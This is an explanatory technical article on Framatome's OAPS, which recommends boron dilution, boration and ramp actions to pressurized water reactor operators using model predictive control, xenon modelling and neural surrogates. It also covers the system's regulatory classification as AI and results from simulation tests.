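# Predictive Operator-Assistance Systems in Nuclear Reactor Control: Methods, Evidence and Safety

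## The control task at a pressurized water reactor and the operator's burden

A predictive assistance system forecasts how a nuclear plant will behave over the coming hours and recommends control actions to the operators, who decide whether to carry them out. The French reactor builder Framatome developed one such system, the Operator Assistance Predictive System (OAPS), for pressurized water reactors. In these reactors, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where water in a separate circuit boils into steam that drives the turbine.

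*The OAPS solution*, by two Framatome engineers (Dupré and Grossetête, 2026), reports that operators sometimes get less than 20 minutes' notice of a power change. The engineers expect this to happen more often as wind and solar power grow. For example, at 13:45 on a sunny, windy day, the grid dispatcher might ask a plant to start cutting its output at 14:00, by 1% of full power a minute, down to half power. An operator enters the new power schedule into the OAPS software. Within seconds, it can recommend new actions, chiefly how much fresh or borated water to inject and when, and forecast the core's condition up to 24 hours ahead. It repeats the calculation as new measurements come in, which the engineers compare to a satellite navigator replanning the route as the car moves. To avoid overloading the operators, it prompts them to change a setting only once every ten minutes.

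Reducing the power of a pressurized water reactor is difficult because two slow processes in the core, the mixing of boron into the coolant and the build-up of xenon in the fuel, keep affecting the reactor long after the turbine has reached its new power.

### How the core follows the turbine

For most nuclear plants, running at constant full output is the most economical and technically simple mode of operation, according to the OECD NEA's 2011 report *Technical and Economic Aspects of Load Following with Nuclear Power Plants*. Load following means changing a plant's output to match demand on the grid.

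When the turbine takes less steam, the steam generators remove less heat from the primary coolant than the core produces, so the coolant warms up. Warmer water is less dense and slows neutrons down less effectively, which lowers the rate of fission. Reactor power therefore drifts down towards turbine power without any control action. But the plant may settle outside its operating limits, the licensed bounds within which operators must keep it. The average coolant temperature has to return to its target, and the plant has two means of bringing it back, both of which work by absorbing neutrons.

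Control rods act within seconds, but they enter the core from above and so suppress fission mainly in the upper part, which shifts power towards the bottom. Boron, dissolved in the coolant as boric acid, absorbs neutrons throughout the core and hardly disturbs the vertical distribution of power, but adjusting its concentration takes minutes to hours.

Engineers measure the vertical imbalance as the axial offset, the difference between the power of the top and bottom halves of the core divided by the total power:

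$$AO = \frac{P_{top} - P_{bottom}}{P_{top} + P_{bottom}}$$

With 52% of the power in the top half of the core and 48% in the bottom half, the axial offset is +4%. A small shift in power uses up much of the allowed range. In one of Dupré and Grossetête's examples, the axial offset is allowed to vary by 5 points either side of its reference value, and moving 2.5% of the core's power from one half to the other changes it by 5 points.

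### Xenon

Fission produces iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of about 6.6 hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. Xenon disappears in two ways. It decays, with a half-life of 9.14 hours, and it also turns into a harmless isotope when it captures a neutron. Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization*, write the balance for each horizontal slice of the core as

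$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \gamma_I P - \lambda_I I$$

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \gamma_X P + \lambda_I I - (\lambda_X + \sigma_X P)\,X$$

Here I and X are the amounts of iodine and xenon, and P is the local power. The γ terms describe the production of each by fission, the λ terms describe their decay, and the σ term describes the removal of xenon by neutrons.

In the second equation, halving P immediately halves the removal of xenon by neutrons, but the supply from iodine, λI, is at first unchanged because the iodine in the fuel formed during the hours at full power. Xenon therefore accumulates for several hours before it peaks and declines. The accumulation lowers the coolant temperature, and the operators have to compensate by removing boron. After a power increase, neutrons burn off xenon faster than iodine replaces it, so the operators have to add boron.

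The same delay can make power oscillate between the top and bottom of the core. If the rods shift power towards the bottom, xenon builds up in the top half, where fewer neutrons remain to remove it, and reduces power there further. Meanwhile, the bottom half produces extra iodine, which decays into xenon over the following hours. Power in the bottom half then falls, and the balance shifts back towards the top. Operators have no instrument that measures iodine or xenon in the core. They see the resulting power imbalance as the axial offset and must infer or calculate its cause.

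### Why flexibility shrinks over a fuel cycle

To lower the boron concentration, operators inject fresh water and let out an equal mass of coolant. This is dilution; the injection of borated water is boration. According to Dupré and Grossetête, the pumps typically manage 10 kg/s for dilution and 3 kg/s for boration. If fresh water enters at a rate q and mixes into a mass of coolant M, the boron concentration C falls as

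$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -\frac{q}{M}\,C$$

If the coolant mass M is 250 tonnes, a round assumption for a large plant and not one of Framatome's figures, then 10 kg a second is 600 kg a minute, or 0.24% of the coolant. Early in the fuel cycle, at 1,000 parts per million (ppm) of boron, a minute of dilution lowers the concentration by 2.4 ppm. Operators gradually reduce the boron to compensate as the uranium depletes, and at 200 ppm a minute of dilution lowers the concentration by only about 0.5 ppm.

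Removing 50 ppm of boron takes about 21 minutes and 13 tonnes of water when the coolant starts at 1,000 ppm, but two hours and 72 tonnes when it starts at 200 ppm. The plant must also store and treat every tonne of coolant it lets out in exchange. A smaller coolant inventory would shorten both times in the same proportion. Boration remains effective throughout the cycle because the injected solution is always far more concentrated than the coolant. The most constrained maneuver is therefore the return to full power late in the cycle, when the boron concentration is low.

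How much this matters depends on the plant's core control system. France has three, called modes A, G and T. Mode A dates from when designers expected constant output, and it relies on a single group of strongly absorbing "black" rods. Modes G and T add a group of weakly absorbing "grey" rods, which can move through the core without distorting the axial offset much. The figures below come from Dupré and Grossetête.

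| Mode | French units | Rods that regulate temperature | Correction of axial offset | Fastest ramp (% of full power per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | One black group | Operator, by boration and dilution | 1–2 early in the fuel cycle, 0.1–0.3 at 80% of the cycle |
| G | 48 | Grey group | Black rods high in the core, which the operator moves indirectly through boron | Up to 5 |
| T | 1 | Grey group | Black rods under automatic control | Up to 5 |

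At these rates, a mode A plant early in its cycle can climb from half to full power in 25 to 50 minutes. At 80% of the way through the cycle, the same climb takes from 2 hours 45 minutes to more than 8 hours. These rates are theoretical maxima, and Dupré and Grossetête think plants often fall short of them because operators struggle to control the axial offset.

Plants do not always need to change power at the maximum rate. Nuclear Engineering International reports that French load following mostly uses ramps of 1.5% a minute or less, with a low point of about half power. A mode A plant can roughly match that with fresh fuel but falls far short near the end of its fuel cycle. Most pressurized water reactors outside France, including the Russian-designed VVERs, run in mode A or its equivalent. Converting one to mode G or T would require a new rod layout, changes to the monitoring and protection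 systems, new safety analyses and a new licensing process. Framatome aims OAPS mainly at owners of mode A or equivalent plants who want more flexibility without that overhaul.

### What the operators do

Two operators usually share a power change. The "secondary" operator looks after the turbine and sets its power target and ramp rate as the grid dispatcher instructs. The "primary" operator looks after the core and, during a ramp, spends most of their effort controlling the axial offset.

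In mode A an automatic controller moves the black rods in response to coolant temperature, and the primary operator controls the axial offset indirectly, by changing the boron concentration. When the turbine ramps down and the coolant warms, the controller inserts the rods to restore the temperature, which shifts the axial offset towards the bottom of the core. The operator then adds boron, which cools the coolant slightly. The controller withdraws the rods to compensate, and power returns to the upper half of the core. Once the ramp ends, xenon starts to build up, and the operator has to switch from boration to dilution and choose the amount carefully, since a wrong amount will set the rods moving again.

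The delay between injection and its effect makes all this harder. Dupré and Grossetête estimate that injected water takes about 5 to 15 minutes to travel through the chemical and volume control circuit to the primary coolant. Framatome's 2024 product sheet for OAPS gives a delay of more than 15 minutes. The difference may reflect different plants or loose rounding, but either figure is long compared with the ramp. In the 14:00 example, with a ten-minute delay, boron injected at 14:10 takes effect at 14:20, when power has fallen by another 10% of full power. An operator who reacts to the current reading will tend to inject, see no response and inject more. When both doses reach the coolant, the axial offset overshoots, and the correction is subject to the same delay.

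With several hours' notice, operators use simulation tools to calculate the volumes and flow rates in advance. The correct values depend on the size and speed of the ramp, the burnup of the fuel and how the core has operated over the previous day or so, and the predictions are never perfect. The primary operator therefore starts from a plan and keeps adjusting it, which demands close attention even from experienced people. A poor adjustment can slow the ramp or force the plant to abandon it. With less than 20 minutes' notice, operators often have time to prepare only one scenario, and if the dispatcher changes the request halfway through, the plan no longer applies.

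Much of this account comes from Framatome, which sells the proposed solution, and Dupré and Grossetête do not count abandoned ramps or measure workload. Other sources agree on where the difficulty lies. Pététrot (2009), in the engineering reference article *Plant operating conditions*, notes that plants normally run under automatic power control and that operators step in mainly at start-up, at shutdown and during some large load changes, when they adjust the boron. *An overview of power reactor kinetics and control in load-following operation modes*, a review from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, concludes, much as Framatome does, that controlling total power is straightforward but controlling its axial distribution is complex, and that operators need predictive software to warn them before they breach a limit and to suggest what to do. However, the French utility EDF has followed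 load for decades, and it told Power Magazine that its success depended on appropriate plant designs and well-trained operators. The task is therefore manageable, at least on plants with grey rods. These sources do not quantify the burden on operators in mode A or the number of errors it causes.

### Layers of control, and where AI could sit

Instrumentation and control refers to the sensors, computers, displays and actuators through which people measure and operate a plant. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) starts with its innermost layer, process automation, which consists of simple controllers that hold one quantity at a set value, such as the water level in a tank. The automatic rod movements of mode A belong to this layer and are a form of closed-loop control, in which the system's output moves equipment directly, without an operator carrying out each action.

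A protection system, built from highly qualified equipment separate from the control system, shuts the reactor down when the plant approaches a safety limit. Suppliers also separate protection from control in their product lines. Framatome's *Integrated I&C solutions across your nuclear power plant* lists reactor protection under safety equipment, and turbine control and the plant computer under operational equipment.

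The operators form the outer layer. They read displays and alarms, follow procedures and act on the automatic systems below them. Operator aids such as OAPS give operators information but do not operate equipment themselves. Dupré and Grossetête therefore expect an installation to need only minor changes to existing equipment and minimal safety classification. Safety classification determines how strictly engineers must design and test equipment.

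AI could have three roles in these layers. It could diagnose, for example by filtering the flood of alarms after a fault or proposing its cause. It could recommend actions, as OAPS does. Or it could act, either as a small controller inside the process automation or, in the extreme case Bye sketches, by running the plant on a path that bypasses the control room. Bye is mainly concerned with what happens when the AI fails. If the AI's inputs and outputs are tightly confined and conventional equipment guards against the consequences of failure, the safety case can rest on that equipment rather than on the AI. Bye does not consider the protection system ready for AI methods.

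In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023–2027, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades uses of AI by how much the human still does. The scale runs from level 1, where AI offers guidance that would not affect plant safety or control, to level 4, where an algorithm operates the plant with no human oversight. At level 2, an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a human vets them and carries them out. OAPS seems to belong at level 2, because its advice concerns boron, turbine power and, on some plants, the rods. The NRC presents the levels as notional and says higher ones may call for closer scrutiny.

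### Narrow goal-seeking AI, and whether an optimizer counts

Narrow goal-seeking AI searches for actions that meet a fixed, human-written objective in one task, and it cannot choose or change that objective. OAPS is an example. Its designers wrote several goals, including holding the axial offset near its reference, finding the fastest permissible ramp and minimizing the water that the plant must treat. The operator picks one, and the software looks for the actions that score best on it but cannot replace it with another. Beja-Battais and colleagues define the first goal as the squared gap between the predicted axial offset and its reference value, summed over 24 hours, which the software tries to minimize.

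People disagree about whether OAPS is AI, even within Framatome. Berland, Corrieri and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI for Enhanced Efficiency and Safety in Nuclear Plants*, a poster for a Euratom conference in Warsaw, present OAPS alongside a neural network and an autonomous four-legged robot. In the accompanying abstract, Berland and colleagues list flexible operation as one of three areas where AI can improve plant performance, with OAPS as the example. Dupré and Grossetête co-authored the poster, but in their own technical paper they never call OAPS AI and describe its method as an "advanced control technique". The method, which does not need to learn from data, simulates a physical model many times, keeps the best sequence of actions and starts again when new measurements arrive.

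Official definitions do not settle whether OAPS is an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act and are not binding, can support either answer. In favor, the Commission counts "the optimisation of some cost function" as an explicit objective of AI systems, includes "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and does not require a system to learn once in use. Against, it excludes programs that apply classical heuristics, and its example closely resembles OAPS: a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without having learned from data. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that the Commission recognizes optimization as an objective of AI systems but places systems for improving mathematical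 optimization out of scope. The NRC's plan is also inconsistent. Its definition of AI includes recommendations that serve "human-defined objectives", which describes OAPS well, but the plan also describes an AI algorithm as a program trained on data, which does not describe OAPS.

A definition based on the goal avoids the problem and is more useful for thinking about safety. If the designers leave something important out of the objective, a solver that has learned nothing will optimize the incomplete formula as thoroughly as a trained network would. Learning matters more for testing, since engineers can inspect a physical model's equations term by term but cannot do the same with a neural network's weights.

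Beja-Battais and colleagues have trained a neural network to imitate the slow physical model that OAPS uses for its long-range plans. The network supplies a first guess, which the physics-based solver then refines into the final answer. This adds learning to a system that had none, but it may move OAPS further from the Commission's definition, because the guidelines exclude machine learning that only speeds up an established optimization or physics simulation.

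## How a predictive assistance system computes its advice

OAPS calculates its advice using model predictive control. In most industries such a controller moves the equipment itself, but OAPS shows the action to an operator. *Enhanced Flexibility of PWRs (Mode A) Using an Efficient NMPC-Based Boration/Dilution System* (Dupré, Grossetete et al., 2021) presented the axial offset strategy that is now standard in OAPS.

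One cycle of the calculation has six steps:

1. Read the latest measurements, such as coolant temperature, axial offset and rod position.
2. Estimate what no instrument measures, chiefly the iodine and xenon at each height in the core.
3. Simulate the next 24 hours for a trial sequence of actions.
4. Score the sequence with the cost function, the formula that states the goal in numbers, and reject it if it breaks a hard constraint.
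5. Adjust the sequence and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the score stops improving or time runs out.
6. Show the operator the first action, then start again.

### What the operator enters and sees

In a demonstration by Dupré and Grossetête, the user enters the scheduled turbine power and the reference value for the axial offset. The schedule contains two power changes, starting 20 and 100 minutes into the run, each at 1% of full power per minute. Shortly after the calculation starts, the screen shows the predicted axial offset, xenon, rod position, coolant temperature and boron for the whole maneuver, so the user can see whether any of them approaches a limit.

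During the maneuver, the graphs show past measurements as solid lines and predictions as dashed lines. Two small tables give the current and the next recommended flow of fresh or borated water. OAPS issues its latest recommendation every ten minutes but recalculates more often than that.

### The model of the core

The simulation in step 3 has to be detailed enough to predict the axial offset and fast enough to run thousands of times. Beja-Battais and colleagues describe the model that OAPS uses for its long-range plans. In their tests, it divides the core into six horizontal slices and applies the iodine and xenon equations to each one. This gives twelve variables, and the position of the control rods is a thirteenth. These thirteen change gradually, so the model has to follow them through time.

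Eight other variables settle so quickly that the model treats them as always in balance: the power of each slice, the boron concentration and the temperature of the water entering the core. For a slice j in the interior of the core, the neutron balance is

$$\rho_j P_j + D\,(P_{j-1} - 2P_j + P_{j+1}) = 0$$

P is the power of a slice. The reactivity ρ measures how strongly the chain reaction in that slice tends to grow or die away, and it depends on the temperature, xenon, rods and boron. The second term describes the neutrons exchanged with the slices above and below, and D sets the strength of this exchange. The model also requires that the power of the slices add up to the turbine's demand and that the inlet temperature follow its programmed value.

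Treating the fast variables this way greatly reduces computation. An earlier version of the model also followed the neutrons through time, although they respond in a fraction of a second while xenon takes hours. *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2025) reports that a standard solver for that version needs time steps of a millisecond or less and takes about 5 seconds to simulate one day.

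### The optimal control problem

The model predicts the outcome of a plan, and the optimal control problem defines which plan is best. In discrete form it is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; J = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_{k+1}, u_k)$$

subject to

$$x_{k+1} = \Phi(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad x_0 = \hat{x}$$

$$AO_{min} \le AO(x_{k+1}) \le AO_{max}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, N | The number of the time step, and how many steps there are: 144 steps of ten minutes make 24 hours |
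| u | The actions the program may choose, in this version the speed of the control rods during each step |
| x | The condition of the core: iodine, xenon, power, rod position, boron and temperature |
| x̂ | The best estimate of the core's condition now |
| w | The scheduled turbine power, which the program has to accept |
| Φ | The simulation, which turns the condition at one step into the condition at the next |
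| ℓ, J | The cost of one step, and the total cost of the plan |

The program chooses the rod speed, although in mode A the operator controls the boron and the rods respond automatically. This works because the core's power has to match the turbine's, so choosing a path for the rods also determines the boron concentration, and vice versa. A change in concentration corresponds to a volume of fresh or borated water.

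Beja-Battais and colleagues use two cost functions:

$$\ell_{AO} = (AO_{k+1} - AO_{ref})^2 \qquad\qquad \ell_{b} = (C_{k+1} - C_k)^2$$

The first is the squared axial offset error, so an error of 4 points scores sixteen times as much as an error of 1 point. The second penalizes changes in the boron concentration C to reduce the volume of water that the plant has to treat, but it measures that volume only indirectly. Lowering the concentration by 40 ppm in one step scores 1,600, while four steps of 10 ppm score 400 in total, although both use the same amount of fresh water.

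The limits on axial offset are hard constraints, so a plan that breaks them is unacceptable however well it scores. Under a soft constraint, a breach would only add a penalty to the plan's score, and the program could accept a small breach in exchange for a large enough gain. Limits on pump flow can also be hard constraints. Limits can vary with power. For the strategy that minimizes effluent, for example, Dupré and Grossetête widen the allowed band of axial offset at half power.

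The program cannot try every plan, because even three possible rod speeds at each of 144 steps would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ plans. Instead, it starts from a guess, works out how small changes to the actions would alter the objective function, adjusts the whole sequence in the direction that lowers that function, and repeats. Beja-Battais and colleagues solved 300 of these problems using about a million simulations and 100 hours of computing. Each problem therefore took some 3,300 simulated days and 20 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds per simulated day.

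A simpler method is available when only the next injection matters. The patent application *Method for controlling a pressurized water reactor* (2025) describes a program that simulates several possible injections in parallel, each over the next 5 to 15 minutes, and interpolates between the results. If one tonne of fresh water would leave the axial offset 0.6 points above its reference and two tonnes would leave it 0.4 points below, interpolation would give 1.6 tonnes. This method needs very little computing, but it does not account for the xenon that will build up over the following hours.

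### A worked example: half power and rising xenon

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a particular plant. A reactor has run at full power for several days and then drops instantly to half power. The operators have already brought the rods and the axial offset to their reference values at the new power. Their remaining task is to deal with xenon over the next four hours.

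Treating the whole core as one node and setting the full-power levels of iodine (I) and xenon (X) to 100 gives, per hour,

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.105\,(100p - I)$$

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = 0.362\,I + 1.4\,p - (0.076 + 0.30\,p)\,X$$

where p is the power as a fraction of full power. The constants follow from the half-lives given earlier, from fission yields of 6.4% for iodine and 0.24% for xenon, and from an assumed removal of xenon by neutrons of 0.30 per hour at full power.

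At full power, production and removal are both 37.6 units an hour. Just after the cut, production has hardly changed, at 36.2 + 0.7 = 36.9 units an hour, but removal has dropped to 22.6, so xenon starts to rise at 14.3 units an hour. Solving the equations gives xenon levels of 112 after one hour, 120 after two, 125 after three and 128 after four.

Two more assumptions connect xenon to the controls. Removing 3 ppm of boron compensates for one unit of xenon. If the operator does not remove this boron, the automatic controller withdraws the rods to compensate, and every 10 ppm not removed raises the axial offset by 1 point. The axial offset limits are 5 points on either side of the reference.

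Under the "full dilution" plan, the operator removes enough boron each hour to offset the rise in xenon. Under the "half dilution" plan, the operator removes half as much boron and uses the control rods to offset the rest.

| Hours after the cut | Xenon | Full dilution: boron removed in the hour (ppm) | Full dilution: axial offset error (points) | Half dilution: boron removed in the hour (ppm) | Half dilution: axial offset error (points) |
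|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 36 | 0 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 120 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 125 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 128 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With the axial offset cost function, full dilution scores 0 and half dilution scores 1.8² + 3.0² + 3.75² + 4.2² ≈ 44, so the program recommends full dilution. With the boron cost function, full dilution scores 36² + 24² + 15² + 9² = 2,178 and half dilution scores a quarter of that, about 545, so the program recommends half dilution. The core, the model and the limits are the same in both cases. For 250 tonnes of coolant starting at 1,000 ppm, full dilution uses about 22 tonnes of fresh water and half dilution uses about 11.

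The program rejects the plan of doing nothing, even though it would score a perfect 0 on the boron cost function. The axial offset error would reach 3.6 points after one hour and 6.0 after two, which breaks the limit. Late in the fuel cycle, the program would also have to reject full dilution, which requires lowering the boron concentration by 36 ppm in the first hour. At 200 ppm, pumps delivering 10 kg/s can lower it by only about 27 ppm in that time.

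Four hours is too short for a real plan. In this example, xenon peaks at 129 a little over five hours after the cut and returns to 100 after about 20 hours, so the operator has to put back all the boron that the plan removed. A 24-hour calculation includes both the dilution and the later boration.

### Estimating iodine and xenon

Every simulation needs a starting point, x̂, which includes the unmeasured iodine and xenon. The published OAPS problem assumes this starting point is known. The 2025 patent application describes one way to obtain it, using a "co-simulator" that runs in real time alongside the reactor. The co-simulator receives measured temperatures, rod positions, boron concentration and neutron flux, and calculates iodine and xenon from those readings and the core's history. In one arrangement, strings of six neutron detectors inside the core provide power readings at six heights.

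This works because old errors fade. If the co-simulator starts with the wrong amount of iodine but receives the correct power from then on, the error halves every 6.6 hours as the iodine decays, leaving about 8% after a day and less than 1% after two. At full power, an error in xenon fades faster because xenon absorbs neutrons as well as decaying, but any remaining error in iodine also causes an error in the xenon it decays into.

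Errors in the model's own coefficients do not fade. Engineers therefore usually add a correction that compares predicted and measured values:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = \Phi(\hat{x}_k, u_k, w_k) + L\,(y_{k+1} - \hat{y}_{k+1})$$

Here y is a set of measurements, ŷ is the model's prediction of them, and the gain L determines how much each discrepancy changes each estimate. The extended Kalman filter, which researchers have applied to xenon since the 1990s, recalculates L at every step from the assumed size of the errors in the model and the instruments. The choice of L matters because one reading can have several explanations. If the axial offset is a point higher than predicted, there may be less xenon in the top of the core than the model estimates, or the rods may absorb fewer neutrons than it assumes. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for the following hours.

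### Delays and model errors

Prompts come ten minutes apart, but injected water can take longer than that to reach the coolant, so a new recommendation may appear before the previous injection has had any effect. To avoid recommending the same dose twice, the program has to account for the water already on its way. *Method for regulating operating parameters of a nuclear reactor* (2023), a US patent on an automatic controller that also uses model predictive control, does this by including a 300-second delay between a command and the boron's response in its model.

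Recalculation limits the errors caused by an inaccurate model. Suppose that in the worked example the model underestimates every hourly rise in xenon by 10%. If the operator followed the original full-dilution plan for four hours, the errors would add up, and the axial offset would end 0.84 points from its reference. If the program measured the result each hour and added the missing boron to the next injection, each error would last only an hour. The deviation would then be 0.36 points after the first hour and 0.09 after the fourth.

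The same process can compensate for an operator who injects less water than the program advised, as long as the program uses the measured flow rather than the flow it recommended. But new measurements correct only the starting point of the forecast. The end of a 24-hour preview still contains whatever error the equations produce over a day, so the operator has reason to trust the first hour of the preview more than the last.

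### What control theory guarantees

Control theorists have proved two properties of model predictive control. The first is recursive feasibility, which means that if a plan that respects every limit exists now, one will exist at every later step. The second is stability, which means that the plant converges to its target and stays there.

The usual proof requires each plan to end in a safe region, where a simple backup controller could keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. After the first action, the program can reuse the remaining 143 steps of the old plan and add one step of the backup controller. If the plant has moved exactly as predicted, this gives a complete new plan that respects every limit. If the cost function also includes a suitable charge for the condition in which the plan ends, then the cost V of the best available plan satisfies

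$$V(x_{k+1}) \le V(x_k) - \ell(x_k, u_k)$$

The cost therefore falls at every step until the plant reaches its target.

The problem that Beja-Battais and colleagues published for OAPS has neither a safe terminal region nor a terminal cost, so this proof does not cover it. A long enough horizon can replace both, but the required length must be proved for the particular model and cost function. In addition, the boron cost function is zero whenever the boron concentration is constant, so it gives the core no target to converge to. Only the hard limits keep the axial offset in range.

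A real plant also violates several assumptions of the proof. The model is never exact, and the dispatcher can change the power schedule without warning. A plan made for the old schedule then offers little protection against exceeding operating limits. Beja-Battais and colleagues tested the program by starting it from plans made for a different power schedule. All of these plans initially exceeded the limits on axial offset. After five rounds of improvement, 5% still did, and after ten, none did.

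The theory assumes there is enough time for those rounds. In the same tests, 20 rounds took about 20 minutes, so ten took about ten minutes, far longer than the few seconds that Dupré and Grossetête report for a new recommendation. The two figures probably describe different calculations, since Framatome lists an "optimal trajectory" and "real time commands" as separate features. The slower calculation appears to be the full 24-hour plan. The difference matters when there is less than 20 minutes' notice, and a program that has to stop early needs to check its plan against the limits before displaying it.

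The proof also assumes that the plant carries out the calculated action exactly and on time. This is reasonable for a motor but questionable for a busy operator, who may act late, inject a different amount or decline the advice. Dupré and Grossetête's demonstration avoids the issue by applying every recommendation automatically to the simulated plant.

Robust versions of model predictive control restore the guarantees for errors up to a known size by planning within tighter limits. In the worked example, a limit of 4 points instead of 5 would rule out half dilution, because the axial offset error reaches 4.2. To apply such a method to advice, engineers would need an upper bound on how late or inaccurately operators carry it out. No method can guarantee feasibility when the equipment is too weak for the task. Dupré and Grossetête acknowledge that in an emergency power change the pumps or rods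 may reach their limits, and the operators may temporarily lose control of the axial offset.

According to the 2023 patent, predictive control of this type "does not have any robustness guarantees". The patent's predictive controller recalculates its commands every 100 seconds and holds them constant in between, which is too slow for grid frequency control, where power can change by 1% a second. The design therefore adds a faster controller made up of linear regulators, each designed for a different operating point between 25% and 100% power. Engineers can calculate the stability margins of these regulators in advance. The predictive controller plans for xenon and the boron delay, and the faster controller corrects deviations between its updates. On a mode A plant with OAPS, the existing automatic rod control makes at least some of these fast corrections.

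Predictive control lacks a general proof, but it does not necessarily perform worse. Dupré, Chevrel and colleagues built one controller of each kind and compared them on a Framatome reactor simulator in *Design and comparison of two advanced core control systems for flexible operation* (2022). Both controllers met the company's technical specifications.

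## Simulation tests of predictive advice for power changes

By 2023, Framatome had tried the standard axial offset strategy on two full-scope simulators. Dupré and Grossetête tested three newer strategies on a simpler reactor simulator developed by Framatome, and they show one simulated scenario for each. These tests did not include an operator, and neither did their demonstration of the standard strategy, which applied all advice automatically.

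### Three OAPS strategies

The first strategy is to find the fastest ramps that keep the plant within its limits. The test covered 24 hours at 80% of the fuel cycle, when dilution is weak, and the plant reduced its power and raised it again twice. The axial offset stayed within 5 points of its reference, even when power fell by more than 2% a minute. As power rose again, OAPS gradually increased the ramp rate while the xenon level fell. In the illustrative core of the previous section, a drop of 9 units of xenon replaces 27 ppm of dilution, the most the pumps can achieve in an hour at 200 ppm. A program that forecasts xenon can therefore schedule the steepest part of the power increase for when the least dilution is needed.

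Dupré and Grossetête report that the strategy can shorten the return to full power, but they do not compare it with a constant ramp or an operator's own plan, so the time saved is unknown. The fast power reductions are less impressive than the return to full power, because boration still works well late in the cycle.

The second strategy cancels xenon oscillations, for example after an emergency power change or a periodic core test. In a 48-hour run at the beginning of the fuel cycle, a cut from full to half power starts an oscillation, which grows for eight hours before OAPS switches on. The standard OAPS strategy holds the axial offset at its reference and lets the xenon settle. The new strategy first moves the axial offset further from its reference, and the iodine and xenon imbalances disappear about 50% faster than with the standard strategy.

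The reason lies in the iodine. Let d be the iodine imbalance, defined like the axial offset as the difference between top and bottom divided by the total. If total power and total iodine are steady, the iodine equation gives

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = \lambda_I\,(AO - d)$$

The imbalance always moves towards the current axial offset. If the imbalance d is +5 points and the reference is zero, holding the axial offset at zero halves the imbalance in 6.6 hours and leaves a quarter after 13 hours. Holding the axial offset at −5 points removes the imbalance completely in 6.6 hours, but the axial offset then has to return to zero. Xenon follows iodine with its own delay, so the right time to start the return depends on two quantities that operators cannot measure. For this reason, Dupré and Grossetête consider the maneuver hard to perform without assistance. They do not define "50% faster", which could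 mean that the imbalances took half as long to disappear or two thirds as long.

The third strategy reduces the amount of water the plant has to treat. Over a 24-hour cycle at the beginning of the fuel cycle, OAPS injected about 25% less fresh and borated water than it did under the standard strategy. The axial offset was allowed to drift much further at half power, where the rods moved in response to xenon and the boron concentration changed less. Both the goal and the limits differed from the baseline, and the test does not separate their effects. A plant whose safety analysis does not allow wider limits should expect a smaller saving. The saving in tonnes could be larger late in the fuel cycle, but Dupré and Grossetête did not simulate that case.

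Both comparisons use OAPS with a different goal as the baseline, so the 50% and 25% figures do not measure how much OAPS would improve an operator's performance. Framatome also markets the system for extended low-power operation, but none of these runs lasts longer than 48 hours.

### A learned first guess for the 24-hour plan

When the dispatcher changes the schedule or the operator selects a different goal, the program needs a new 24-hour plan. Control engineers usually start the search from the previous plan, which works well if little has changed but badly after an abrupt change. In April 2026, Beja-Battais and colleagues tested whether a surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slower physics simulation, could provide a better starting point.

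The physics model simulated 10,000 days of load following in less than an hour. A neural network was trained on 80% of the results and checked on the rest. The network receives the core's current condition, its condition ten minutes earlier, the planned action and the turbine power, and predicts the core's condition ten minutes ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a 24-hour forecast 100 to 500 times faster than the physics solver.

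All the candidate networks were very small by current standards, with at most 30,000 adjustable parameters, but their accuracy differed greatly by type. A transformer, the design behind large language models, had a mean squared error of 35 on the checking data, compared with 1,697 for a recurrent network and 2,039 for a plain feed-forward one. After five rounds of refinement, plans that started from the guesses of the two less accurate networks typically scored about 70% worse than plans that started from no rod movement.

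The method has two stages:

1. A quick search finds the plan with the lowest cost according to the network. It takes up to 5% of the computing time, or about a minute, and treats the axial offset limits as soft constraints.
2. The full solver starts from that plan and refines it with the physics model and the hard limits.

An earlier result shows why the second stage is necessary. In 2025, Beja-Battais and colleagues trained a different surrogate, built from decision trees, to forecast the core over 24 hours. In one run, the predicted coolant temperature and rod position drifted from the correct values at around 800 minutes. Because they drifted together in a physically consistent way, an operator would have had little reason to doubt the forecast.

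Beja-Battais and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the first guess. Let M be the surrogate's largest forecast error over all permitted plans, and let K be the most that one unit of forecast error can change the cost. The surrogate's estimate of any plan's cost is then wrong by at most KM. Write J for the true cost, J̃ for the surrogate's estimate, u* for the best plan and û for the plan with the lowest estimate. Then

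$$J(\hat{u}) \le \tilde{J}(\hat{u}) + KM \le \tilde{J}(u^*) + KM \le J(u^*) + 2KM$$

so the first guess costs at most 2KM more than the best plan. If the cost function is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount μ, the plans themselves must be close:

$$\lVert u^* - \hat{u} \rVert \le 2\sqrt{\frac{KM}{\mu}}$$

Making the surrogate four times as accurate halves this distance. The bound assumes strong convexity, which Beja-Battais and colleagues concede is unlikely in the reactor problem. It also assumes that the quick search finds the lowest estimate, although the search stops after a minute, and it ignores the axial offset limits. Because the researchers do not calculate M for the trained network, the bound explains why accuracy helps but does not give a usable margin. As the bound suggests, the first guesses in the experiments improved as the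 network became more accurate. Training on 3,000 simulated days still produced clear gains, but training on 1,000 did not.

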